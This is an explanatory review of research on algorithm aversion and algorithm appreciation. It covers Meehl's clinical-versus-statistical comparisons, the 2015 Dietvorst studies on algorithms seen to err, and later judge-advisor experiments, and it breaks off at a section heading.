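# Algorithm aversion: whether the finding replicates, and how to design experiments that label the source of advice or content

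## What algorithm aversion means and how it is tested

Algorithm aversion is the reported tendency of people to avoid advice, decisions or content, or to rate them lower, because they come from an algorithm. Researchers in this field use "algorithm" to mean any formula or fixed rule that turns information into a prediction or judgement, including both a points table that a clerk fills in by hand and a machine-learning system.

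Suppose two groups of people have to predict a share price, and both receive the same forecast. One group is told that it comes from a statistical model, and the other that it comes from a financial expert. If the first group generally gives the forecast less weight, the forecast itself cannot explain the difference. *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment of this kind on stock prices. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), where the term originates, cites it as evidence that people give human input more weight.

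An item's source label is what participants are told about who or what produced it, whether or not that is true. The actual source is whoever or whatever produced the item. A label effect is the difference between people's responses to the same item under two source labels.

### Why the question arose

Interest in these reactions grew out of a long series of studies comparing the predictions of formulas and experts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many pointed to success on parole. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists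 did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The count also covered every parolee, including the many whose cases the psychiatrists left undecided.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 16 to 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions, depending on how strictly one selects them. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his tally. In all but one study, the statistical prediction was about as accurate as the clinician's or more accurate. A later review by Grove and Meehl covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 and the clinician in 8. In the other 64 they were about equally accurate, with a gap smaller than that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues,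 2000) puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. That is modest, but in most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more.

Meehl also noted that the experts did not believe formulas could outperform them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, suggest that this may be the first scholarly mention of distrust of algorithms, and note that decades passed before anyone tested the idea. Until then, the evidence was anecdotal. In 1986 Meehl listed reasons for the resistance, including ignorance of the data, fear of losing work to someone with a master's degree in biometry, and a feeling that an equation treats a person as an object. All of this concerned professionals whom the formulas had outperformed, so it was still unclear whether laypeople with no career at stake would react the same way.

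### Two senses of the term

In the strict sense, algorithm aversion means being less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues set out to demonstrate aversion in this sense. In the broad sense, it means treating the same advice, decision or content less favourably when the label names an algorithm than when it names a person. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite pattern for advice, in which people give the same advice more weight when the label names an algorithm.

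A test of the strict sense compares people who have seen the algorithm err with people who have not. Participants don't need to see an error in a test of the broad sense, which compares responses to the same item under two source labels. Either form of aversion can occur without the other. People might initially trust an algorithm at least as much as a person, then quickly stop using it after seeing it make a mistake. Or they might distrust it from the start and trust it no less after seeing its mistakes.

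Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested both senses in one experiment. They had 452 people make forecasts with help from an imperfect advisor, varying whether the advisor was human or algorithmic and whether participants had already watched it perform. People who had not watched it relied equally on the two advisors, although the researchers had predicted algorithm appreciation. People who had seen the advisor err relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but this difference disappeared when the advisor visibly improved over time. The experiment therefore supports the strict sense of algorithm aversion but not the broad one. The lack of support for the broad sense is less conclusive, because 452 people spread over several conditions are too few to rule out a small label effect, and the task was a forecast with a right answer, where personal taste plays no part.

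Published work often blurs the broad and strict senses of the term. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from 24 publications. One definition, that people discount computer-based advice more than identical human advice, matches the broad sense. Another, that people ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, is close to the strict sense. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, even though participants in that paper who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human.

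For Filiz and colleagues, algorithm aversion also requires that people know the algorithm is the better option, because only then is declining to use it clearly a mistake. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. The choice of definition affects how to interpret a label effect, because people who know nothing about the accuracy of either source have to guess, and guessing in favour of the human need not be irrational.

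### Three experimental tasks

In a choice task, participants pick the forecaster or decision-maker they want to rely on, often for a payment that depends on the result. Filiz and colleagues had each participant make one choice between a specialised algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time and human experts who succeed 60% of the time to perform a service. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts lowered their expected payment from €2.80 to €2.40. The service varied between participants, from evaluating MRI scans to selecting recipes, and people rejected the algorithm more often when an error would have had serious consequences.

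A choice like this is easy to interpret in money terms, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because mild preference and deep distrust produce the same answer. The experiment also doesn't fit either of the two senses neatly, because participants read about the algorithm's failure rate but didn't watch it fail, and the two options differed in accuracy as well as source.

Revision tasks give a finer measure. In a judge-advisor system, a participant makes an estimate, sees advice and then makes a final estimate. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. They labeled the advice as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 ...", but it came from neither. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the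 correct count, taken from the publisher of the photographs.

The usual outcome in such a task is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 140 and ends at 120 has moved 20 of the 40 units, which gives 20/40 = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Scores can fall outside that range. With the same first estimate and advice, a final answer of 150 gives 1.25, and a final answer of 90 gives −0.25. Logg and colleagues follow common practice and reset scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes in the final answer shift it a lot. For example, a participant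 who moves only from 138 to 142 after advice of 140 scores 2.

When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, it is generally most accurate to average it with one's own estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give it a weight of only 0.30–0.35. A weight of 0.3 on an algorithm's advice is thus not a sign of algorithm aversion, since people discount human advice about as much. To separate distrust of algorithms from ordinary attachment to one's own opinion, an experiment has to compare responses to the same advice under algorithm and human labels.

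For psychological reasons, people might also endorse an advisor and then not act on its advice. Logg and colleagues point to evidence that people cling to an intuitive judgement even while admitting that another is more likely to be right. Weight of advice measures how far people move their own estimates toward the advice they receive.

In rating tasks, participants read a text, look at an image or consider an argument that carries a source label, and then score it, for instance on quality, trustworthiness or how far they agree. In an early study from 1998, described by Logg and colleagues, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga gave people arguments about logic problems. People agreed more with an argument when it was labelled "expert system" than when the same argument was labelled "human". Ratings suit material with no correct answer, such as a poem or a news story, where weight of advice would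 make no sense. However, the score usually has no consequences for the person who gives it, whereas a bad choice or a bad final estimate can cost them money.

### Reading the experiments

All three tasks depend on assigning labels to participants at random. The groups then differ beforehand only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the groups grow. Without random assignment, people who already like computers might end up in the algorithm group, and their enthusiasm would look like an effect of the label. Researchers can partly check whether the groups started out alike. In the first crowd-counting experiment, the group with algorithmic advice was more confident in its initial guesses across the whole session. Bogert and colleagues found no significant difference on the very first question, before anyone had seen advice, which suggests that the extra confidence came from the treatment.

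In a between-participant design, each person sees only one label. In a within-participant design, each person sees both, on different items or at different times, so researchers can compare the same person's answers under the two labels. This removes much of the noise that comes from some people being more open to advice than others. In the crowd-counting experiments, the algorithm label raised weight of advice by 0.108 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.158) when separate groups saw each label. When each participant saw five pictures under each label, the estimate was 0.069 and the interval was narrower (0.052 to 0.086), even though the analysis included slightly fewer answers. However, participants who see both labels can easily guess what the researcher is studying, and may adjust their answers to look consistent or fair.

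Researchers compare results across different scales with a standardised effect size, most commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, average weight of advice was 0.45 under an algorithm label and 0.30 under a human one, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35. The difference is 0.15 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.36, so d is about 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the algorithm-label group would outscore a random member of the human-label group about 62% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. Papers differ in which average they subtract from the other, so the same effect can be positive in one paper and negative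 in another.

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analyses before collecting the data. It guards against mistaking noise for a real pattern, which can happen when a researcher tries several of the many reasonable analyses a data set allows. For example, Bogert and colleagues noticed after their first two experiments that more accurate participants seemed to rely more on algorithmic advice, and they registered that as a hypothesis for the third. They then discovered that extreme values had produced the pattern. The effect was absent from all three experiments when they used a measure of accuracy that outliers could not distort. They could still change the measure after registering the hypothesis, but they had to explain the change.

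A single experiment can mislead even if it was registered, so researchers repeat experiments. A direct replication is a new study that repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. If the result does not recur, either the original finding was a fluke or it depends on something that has since changed, such as the participants' experience with computers. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure. If it succeeds, the claim holds beyond one set-up, but a failure is harder to interpret because the new procedure may be at fault.

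The experiment by Berger and colleagues is a conceptual replication of the strict claim because participants decided how far to rely on an advisor they had seen err, whereas those in the 2015 studies chose between two forecasters. An experiment that only changes the source label, without showing participants an error, is neither a direct nor a conceptual replication of that claim, so its result is not evidence for or against the 2015 finding.

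## The original experiments on algorithms seen to err

In a radio interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Dietvorst recalled that he and his colleagues had expected people in their experiments to dislike an algorithm at first and use it more once they saw how well it forecast. Instead, people were willing to use the algorithm until they saw it make a mistake, and after that very few wanted it. The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues presents five studies of this effect.

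### Two tasks and four conditions

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, participants played an MBA admissions officer. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as work experience and admissions test score, and predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a combined measure of grades, respect from fellow students and career success. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants predicted where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers from five facts about the state, such as its population rank and number of major airports. The researchers built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of facts.

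Study 1 began with a practice stage of 15 applicants. In the human condition, participants made a forecast for each applicant and then saw the correct answer. In the model condition, they made no forecasts and saw the model's forecasts beside the correct answers. People in the model-and-human condition made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the control group skipped the stage. Everyone then faced ten new applicants, with $1 paid for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the correct answer. Before starting, they had to choose whether all ten payments would depend on their own forecasts or on the model's.

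Study 1 had 361 participants in a university laboratory. Study 2 (206 people) put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied the payment rule. Study 3a (410 people, online) switched to the airline task, with ten practice forecasts and a single paid forecast worth up to $1. Study 3b repeated it with 1,036 people because, according to a footnote, the team had seen weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a and wanted to make sure that Study 3a's result was not due to chance. In Study 4 (354 people), the researchers matched each participant with one person from Study 1, showed them what that person had seen, and offered that person's forecasts, instead of the participant's own, as the alternative to the model.

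The model forecast more accurately than people did in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Betting on one's own forecasts was therefore a mistake, though it cost little in Study 1, where the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own would have earned $1.38.

### What participants chose

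Two reanalyses of the public data give the number of people who chose the model in each condition. *An example data analysis*, by Jason Collins, covers Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of online teaching material, covers Study 3b. The confidence ratings in the table come from the 2015 paper and run from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| | Control | Human | Model | Model-and-human |
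|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chose the model | 65% (59 of 91) | 63% (57 of 90) | 26% (23 of 90) | 23% (21 of 90) |
| Study 1: confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Study 1: confidence in own forecasts | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Study 3b: chose the model | 54% (145 of 267) | 60% (157 of 261) | 44% (111 of 253) | 42% (106 of 255) |
| Study 3b: confidence in the model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
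| Study 3b: confidence in own forecasts | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

In Study 1, 64% of the people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, compared with 24% of those who had. In Study 3b, the shares were 57% and 43%. The share also dropped significantly in Studies 3a and 4.

Both reanalyses match the published numbers. *Reproducing the original findings* also ran the paper through statcheck, a program that checks whether a paper's statistics are consistent with one another, and found no inconsistencies. These checks make arithmetic errors unlikely, but they reuse the original data, so they don't show whether the result would recur with new people. *Replication report resources*, a companion chapter, lists one published replication of Study 3b, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, which found an effect of similar size. Dropout could also be a concern, since 187 people left Study 3b before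 making the choice. The remaining groups were close in size, so it is unlikely that one condition lost many more people than another.

The control group matters most for the later dispute. In Study 1, nearly two-thirds of its members bet on a model they had never seen forecast. In Study 3b, 54% of the control group (145 of 267) did so, a result that an evenly divided population could easily produce by chance. But adding the human condition, whose participants had not seen the model forecast either, brings the total to 302 of 528, which is very unlikely to be chance. People without experience of the model therefore tended to prefer it, by a wide margin in Study 1 and a smaller one in Study 3b. The instructions may have contributed, because they described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts" but included no similar praise of participants' own judgement.

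The choice also reflects how people view the human forecaster, not just the algorithm. In one version of Study 2, people earned the dollar if a forecast was within 20 percentiles, and more of them chose their own forecasts than when pay depended on average error. Their confidence in the model was about the same as under the stricter payment rules (2.84 against 2.73), but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). People also chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts (Study 4) than when it was their own (Study 1), although this compares two separate experiments.

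### How the study became evidence of a general dislike

Logg and colleagues give two examples of papers that cite these experiments as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) cite the 2015 paper for the claim that "humans are trusted more than computers", but the control group's results in Study 1 contradict that. The other paper is less clearly wrong. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) write that people reject models in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the models perform better. This fairly describes the model-and-human condition, but not the other three.

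Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, make the same complaint about citations of the 2015 paper. By "non-compensatory" they mean an aversion so strong that no advantage in accuracy could offset it. They found a similar misreading of a 2019 study of medical AI by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge. Patients in that study resisted the AI when it was as accurate as a human provider, but at least two later papers cited the study as showing that patients resist a more accurate AI.

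Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) give both readings of the 2015 paper in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They cite it among their sources for a "general preference" for human recommendations, and on the same page they point out that its control groups preferred the algorithm.

The original wording partly explains why a reader could take the term in its broad sense. The abstract introduces algorithm aversion as the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, and only then discusses the effect of seeing errors. It also describes people as "especially averse" after seeing an algorithm perform, which implies that they were somewhat averse before.

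In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo raised an early objection to the word "aversion", arguing that someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food. People might also choose humans because they believe that humans can draw on background knowledge the model lacks. That belief may be wrong, but it would then be a factual error about forecasting rather than a sign of distaste.

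### Intolerance of errors or disappointment with accuracy

Participants who saw the model make mistakes also learned how accurate it was. If they had expected it to be much more accurate, losing confidence in it would be sensible even if they judged algorithms and humans by the same standard.

Participants had expected the model to do much better. In Study 1, the control group guessed that 47% of its forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The true figure was about 18%, since each such forecast paid $1 and the model would have earned $1.78 over ten. People in the model condition guessed 28%, so watching the model had made their estimate more accurate, though still too high. They also guessed that 33% of their own forecasts would be that close, when the true figure was about 14%. Anyone with these two beliefs would expect to earn more by betting on themselves, so their mistake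 was to overrate their own forecasts, which they had not yet tested.

This explanation works less well for the model-and-human condition, where participants could compare the two records. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in this condition (83%) saw the model do better than the human. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast. In Study 3a the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.11). On average, the model-and-human group in Study 1 estimated that 37% of the model's forecasts and 32% of their own would earn the dollar, but 77% of them bet on themselves. A few people with very high estimates for the model could have raised its average, but disappointment with its accuracy still can't easily explain why so many people bet on the forecaster that the group rated lower on average.

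Dietvorst and colleagues answer the objection mainly by comparing reactions to human and model errors. In all four studies that varied whether people saw the model make forecasts, those who had seen them were significantly less confident in the model. Only in Study 4 were people significantly less confident in the human after seeing the human's forecasts. In Studies 1 and 3b, practising the task themselves did not make people significantly more willing to hand it to the model, although their own errors were larger than the model's.

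That is good evidence of an asymmetry, but people know their own abilities from long experience, so ten or fifteen forecasts should change their view of themselves less than their view of an unfamiliar model. In Study 4, where the human forecaster was also a stranger, the contrast was much smaller. Watching only the model lowered confidence in the model by 0.44 points, and watching only the stranger lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32 points. Watching both lowered confidence in the model by about as much as watching it alone, but lowered confidence in the stranger by only 0.14 points.

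The asymmetry also shrinks when participants estimate accuracy in numbers. Controls in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and people who had watched it expected 15. Controls expected to rank 17 perfectly themselves, and people who had practised expected 8. Both estimates fell by about half but remained far above the true figures of 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. Estimates of average error give some support to the original interpretation. The model-and-human group in Study 3b thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it actually missed by 4.4, but they judged their own average error almost exactly right. In Study 3a, the model-and-human group also overestimated the model's average error (6.1 ranks against a true 4.3) but not their own (7.4 against 8.5). However, controls in Study 3a guessed 7.5 for the model, so watching it does not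 seem to have made those participants more pessimistic.

The third problem is that participants gave all these ratings after choosing a forecaster, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. Each person also gave the ratings only once. The drop in confidence is therefore a difference between groups, and the experiments did not measure anyone's confidence both before and after an error.

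The data count against one other explanation, that people choose humans in the hope of a perfect forecast. In every condition where the researchers asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to get a forecast exactly right. In later work described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti propose a version of this explanation. They suggest that people in uncertain situations like the fact that human performance varies more, because this offers a better chance of a very good forecast along with a higher risk of a very bad one. That may be true elsewhere, but it fits poorly with what participants in the 2015 studies believed about the model.

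A cleaner test would attribute the same errors to a human and to an algorithm. In the 2015 studies, the two forecasters made different errors, and the human's were usually larger. The studies also had no condition in which people learned how accurate the model was without watching it forecast. Studies that state a source's accuracy outright come closer to providing that condition, and a later section covers them.

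### Identical errors and what counts as normal

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two experiments, with 1,199 participants in total, in which a human and an algorithm made the same errors. In the first, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, and the officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30 from students who never graduated. In the second, an analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

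The researchers suspected that people judge an option harshly when it is unusual, and that the algorithm is the unusual option in most experiments. They therefore also varied which option they described as conventional. Participants read that this option had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the field used it, and that the organisation depended on it.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it worried them, on scales from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. When using humans was the convention, the admissions algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When using algorithms was the convention, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points, and in the loudspeaker experiment from 0.69 to 0.23. People judged the algorithm more harshly than the human for the same error even when algorithms were the convention, but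 much of the difference depended on which was conventional.

Recommendations for the future changed even more. Participants chose between humans and algorithms after reading about the errors of only one of them.

| Still recommended the one that erred | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans conventional | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms conventional | 18% | 19% |
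| Loudspeakers, humans conventional | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms conventional | 7% | 31% |

Tariq and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the status quo. Some of it may instead reflect sensible judgement by participants, since ten years of service and an 85% share of the field suggest that a method works, and replacing something an organisation depends on is risky. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the description of the convention always combined all three features. The researchers did not preregister either study.

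The design is also an incomplete test of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because every participant read about errors. Without a comparison group that rated an error-free algorithm, the results don't show whether participants judged the algorithm's errors more harshly or thought less of it from the outset.

### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

In Studies 2 to 4 of the 2015 paper, participants compared the model with the human on particular abilities. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may help explain why an algorithm's errors might count against it more than a human's would, since a model that can't learn will keep making the same errors.

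Reich and colleagues tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had evaluated personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On scales from 1 to 7, they trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62) and thought the psychologist was much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48).

In the next study, half of the 400 participants read that accuracy had been 60% over the first three months, 70% over the first six and 80% over the year. The others read only the 80% figure. The history of improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, level with trust in the psychologist, which hardly moved (4.96 and 4.97). Because the researchers assigned the histories at random, this is stronger evidence than the correlation between trust and beliefs about learning. It also fits the earlier finding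 by Berger and colleagues that the penalty for errors disappeared when people watched an algorithm improve. The history might simply have led readers to expect future accuracy above 80%, though that is close to believing that the algorithm can learn.

These studies are less informative about whether errors cause the distrust. In the opening study, Reich and colleagues gave 200 people no performance record and asked whom they would trust more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the algorithm). The average was 26 for predicting personality traits and 34 for recommending a disease treatment. These participants favoured the human before reading about any mistakes, unlike the control group in Study 1 of the 2015 paper. However, they were comparing the algorithm with a psychologist or a doctor, while the 2015 control group compared it with their own untrained judgement.

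Giving people some control over an algorithm can also make them more willing to use it. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

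## Attempts to reproduce the aversion with numerical advice

In the 2015 experiments, participants chose between two forecasters that made different errors. In a judge-advisor system, researchers can avoid this difference by giving everyone identical advice, errors included, and changing only the label. The paper that named algorithm appreciation used this task and found that people moved further towards advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But its participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so it tested only the broad sense of algorithm aversion. A few later experiments with numerical advice have tested reactions to errors, and their results conflict.

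### Experiments in which people favoured the algorithm

In Experiment 1A by Logg and colleagues, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. In Experiment 1B, participants forecast the positions of ten songs on that week's Billboard Hot 100 chart. In Experiment 1C, participants read about a man or a woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date, and how much he or she would enjoy having dinner with the date.

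In all three experiments the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully present the same number as the output of an algorithm or as the opinion of other people. In Experiment 2 and a later follow-up, the human label referred to one person instead of a group.

| Experiment | Participants | Human source | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
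|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: body weight | 202 | Participants in a past experiment | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B: song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C: romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2: body weight | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Follow-up: visual estimate | 671 | One person out of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In all five results, people gave the algorithm's advice between 0.10 and 0.16 more weight. That consistency makes a fluke unlikely, although Experiment 2 compared only 102 people (p = 0.038) and the team ran Experiment 1A before it began preregistering its studies. In Experiment 1A, people's average confidence also rose more when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm (from 71 to 80 out of 100) than when the same advice was labeled as coming from people (from 71 to 75).

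It is less clear what participants thought the algorithm was. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, 42% mentioned mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Most people therefore had a reasonable idea of what an algorithm is, but the labels gave them little information about the particular algorithm. In Experiment 1B, the human label included how many people were behind the forecast, while the algorithm label gave no details. Participants may have imagined a system built on years of chart data and trusted it for that reason. That would still be a label effect, but caused by a belief about accuracy rather than a liking for algorithms.

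The follow-up described the sources more fully, as either one person picked at random from a pool of 314 or an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. The advice could differ in accuracy between the two groups, so the gap of 0.10 can't be attributed to the label alone. The experiment better measures how much people underuse good advice. By the researchers' benchmark, people should move halfway towards one person's guess and all the way to an average of 314 guesses. They fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. People can favour an algorithm over a person and still give its advice far too little weight.

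Researchers in the field did not expect these results. In Experiment 1D, 119 of them studied the materials from Experiment 1C, read about how people usually respond to advice, and predicted the outcome for a chance at a $100 bonus. Most of the invitations went out through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. On average, the researchers predicted that human advice would get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it got about 0.11 less. Senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students.

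### Choosing an advisor, trusting oneself and being an expert

Experiments 1A to 1C showed each person only one source, whereas earlier studies that found aversion often had people choose between two. Comparing a human and an algorithm side by side might make people notice what the algorithm lacks. Experiment 2 therefore included a third group, who chose their advisor before seeing any advice. Of the 52 people in this group, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm over another participant, so direct comparison did not produce aversion, at least when the alternative was a stranger with no special skill at guessing weights.

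In Experiment 3, participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another participant's. Logg and colleagues used only the control condition of the airline task from Study 3a of the 2015 paper, in which people choose a forecaster without having seen any forecasts. The 403 participants could earn up to $1 for an accurate estimate. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

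The reason may be that people reported more confidence in their own estimate (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53), while confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72). Studies that compare an algorithm with the participant's own forecast therefore make people look more averse to algorithms than they are. This can explain why fewer people choose the algorithm overall, but it can't explain the 2015 paper's finding about seeing errors, because the groups in that paper chose between the same two options.

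Experiment 4 compared 301 online participants with 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016
- a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year
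- the United Kingdom triggering Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the European Union, before July 2017

The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and the difference between the two samples was significant (p = 0.025). The professionals' result shows resistance to advice in general, but it doesn't show algorithm aversion, which would be a preference for human advice.

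Logg and colleagues also report that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the online participants. This comparison rests on three events. For one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, but a government imposed sanctions two days before the deadline, so anyone who followed the advice closely did badly on that question. The groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the online group was about evenly split. It would take many more questions to establish how much accuracy experts lose by ignoring algorithms.

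### Harder tasks and bad advice

Bogert and colleagues also found appreciation in their crowd-counting experiments, and proposed task difficulty as a possible reason its strength varies. Each participant saw five easy and five hard pictures, which showed between 15 and 5,000 people. The easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones, so the two kinds differed in little besides the number of people.

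The algorithm label had a larger effect on hard pictures in all three experiments. The additional weight was 0.036 in the first (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068), 0.038 in the second (0.002 to 0.074) and 0.037 in the third (0.004 to 0.071). Three nearly identical estimates from separate groups are more convincing than any one of them, although each interval comes close to zero. In the second experiment, the estimate for easy pictures was 0.027 (−0.013 to 0.067), so the label may have made no difference there.

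This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues, who found no link between difficulty and reliance on advice in Experiment 1A. But they asked people how hard they found a single task, while Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty itself, which is a much stronger test. A third team, cited by Bogert and colleagues, found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. The pattern may therefore be specific to counting and similar problems, where a computer has an obvious advantage once there are too many people to count by eye.

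The third experiment comes closer to testing how people respond to errors. The advice was the correct count for half of the pictures and twice the correct count for the other half. Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it was labeled as coming from a crowd and a little over 0.14 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The reduction was 0.035 larger for the algorithm, with a confidence interval (0.001 to 0.068) that barely excludes zero.

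Even so, the estimates imply that people gave bad advice more weight when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd. Being wrong reduced the weight given to the algorithm's advice more, but that weight was higher to begin with. Participants also had to notice the bad advice by looking at the picture, because the procedure never revealed the true count. In the 2015 studies, people who had watched the model knew exactly how far off each forecast was.

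### Advisors that participants see make mistakes

*Understanding algorithm aversion*, by Prahl and Van Swol, reports an early experiment in which the advice included errors. The experiment did not reproduce the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. Logg and colleagues group it with the 2015 paper and their own work as studies in which people were willing to rely on an algorithm before they saw it err.

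*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, most directly challenges the strict claim. It describes two preregistered studies in which everyone received identical advice under different labels, along with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers had expected aversion and wanted to reduce it with hybrid advice, which combines the work of a human and an algorithm. But participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the human's, and they gave hybrid advice no more weight than purely algorithmic advice, however the researchers combined the two.

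Darrah and colleagues conclude that people discount advice less as soon as they believe an algorithm contributed to it. If people distrusted algorithms for making errors that a human would catch, hybrid advice should have reassured them more than advice from an algorithm alone.

The abstract describes both studies as well powered but gives no sample sizes or estimates, and no full paper seems to be available yet. Readers therefore can't tell how much more weight participants gave the algorithm's advice, or how small an aversion the studies could have detected. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (Schultze and Darrah, 2025), an earlier abstract, reports one preregistered study with the same aim and result. Two of the researchers worked on both projects, and the 2025 study may well be one of the two from 2026, so it would be unwise to count them as three separate results.

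Schultze and Darrah also claim more broadly that most judge-advisor experiments find either appreciation or no difference, and that the few that report aversion have methodological problems that prevent firm conclusions. The abstract doesn't identify those few studies or describe the problems, so readers can't yet check the second part of the claim.

The first part fits the experiments by Logg and colleagues and by Bogert and colleagues. But it is weak evidence about aversion in the strict sense because, as Schultze and Darrah themselves point out, few judge-advisor studies give people the information they would need to work out that an algorithm is good but imperfect. This may explain why most experiments don't find strict aversion.

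### One bad forecast and eighteen days of them

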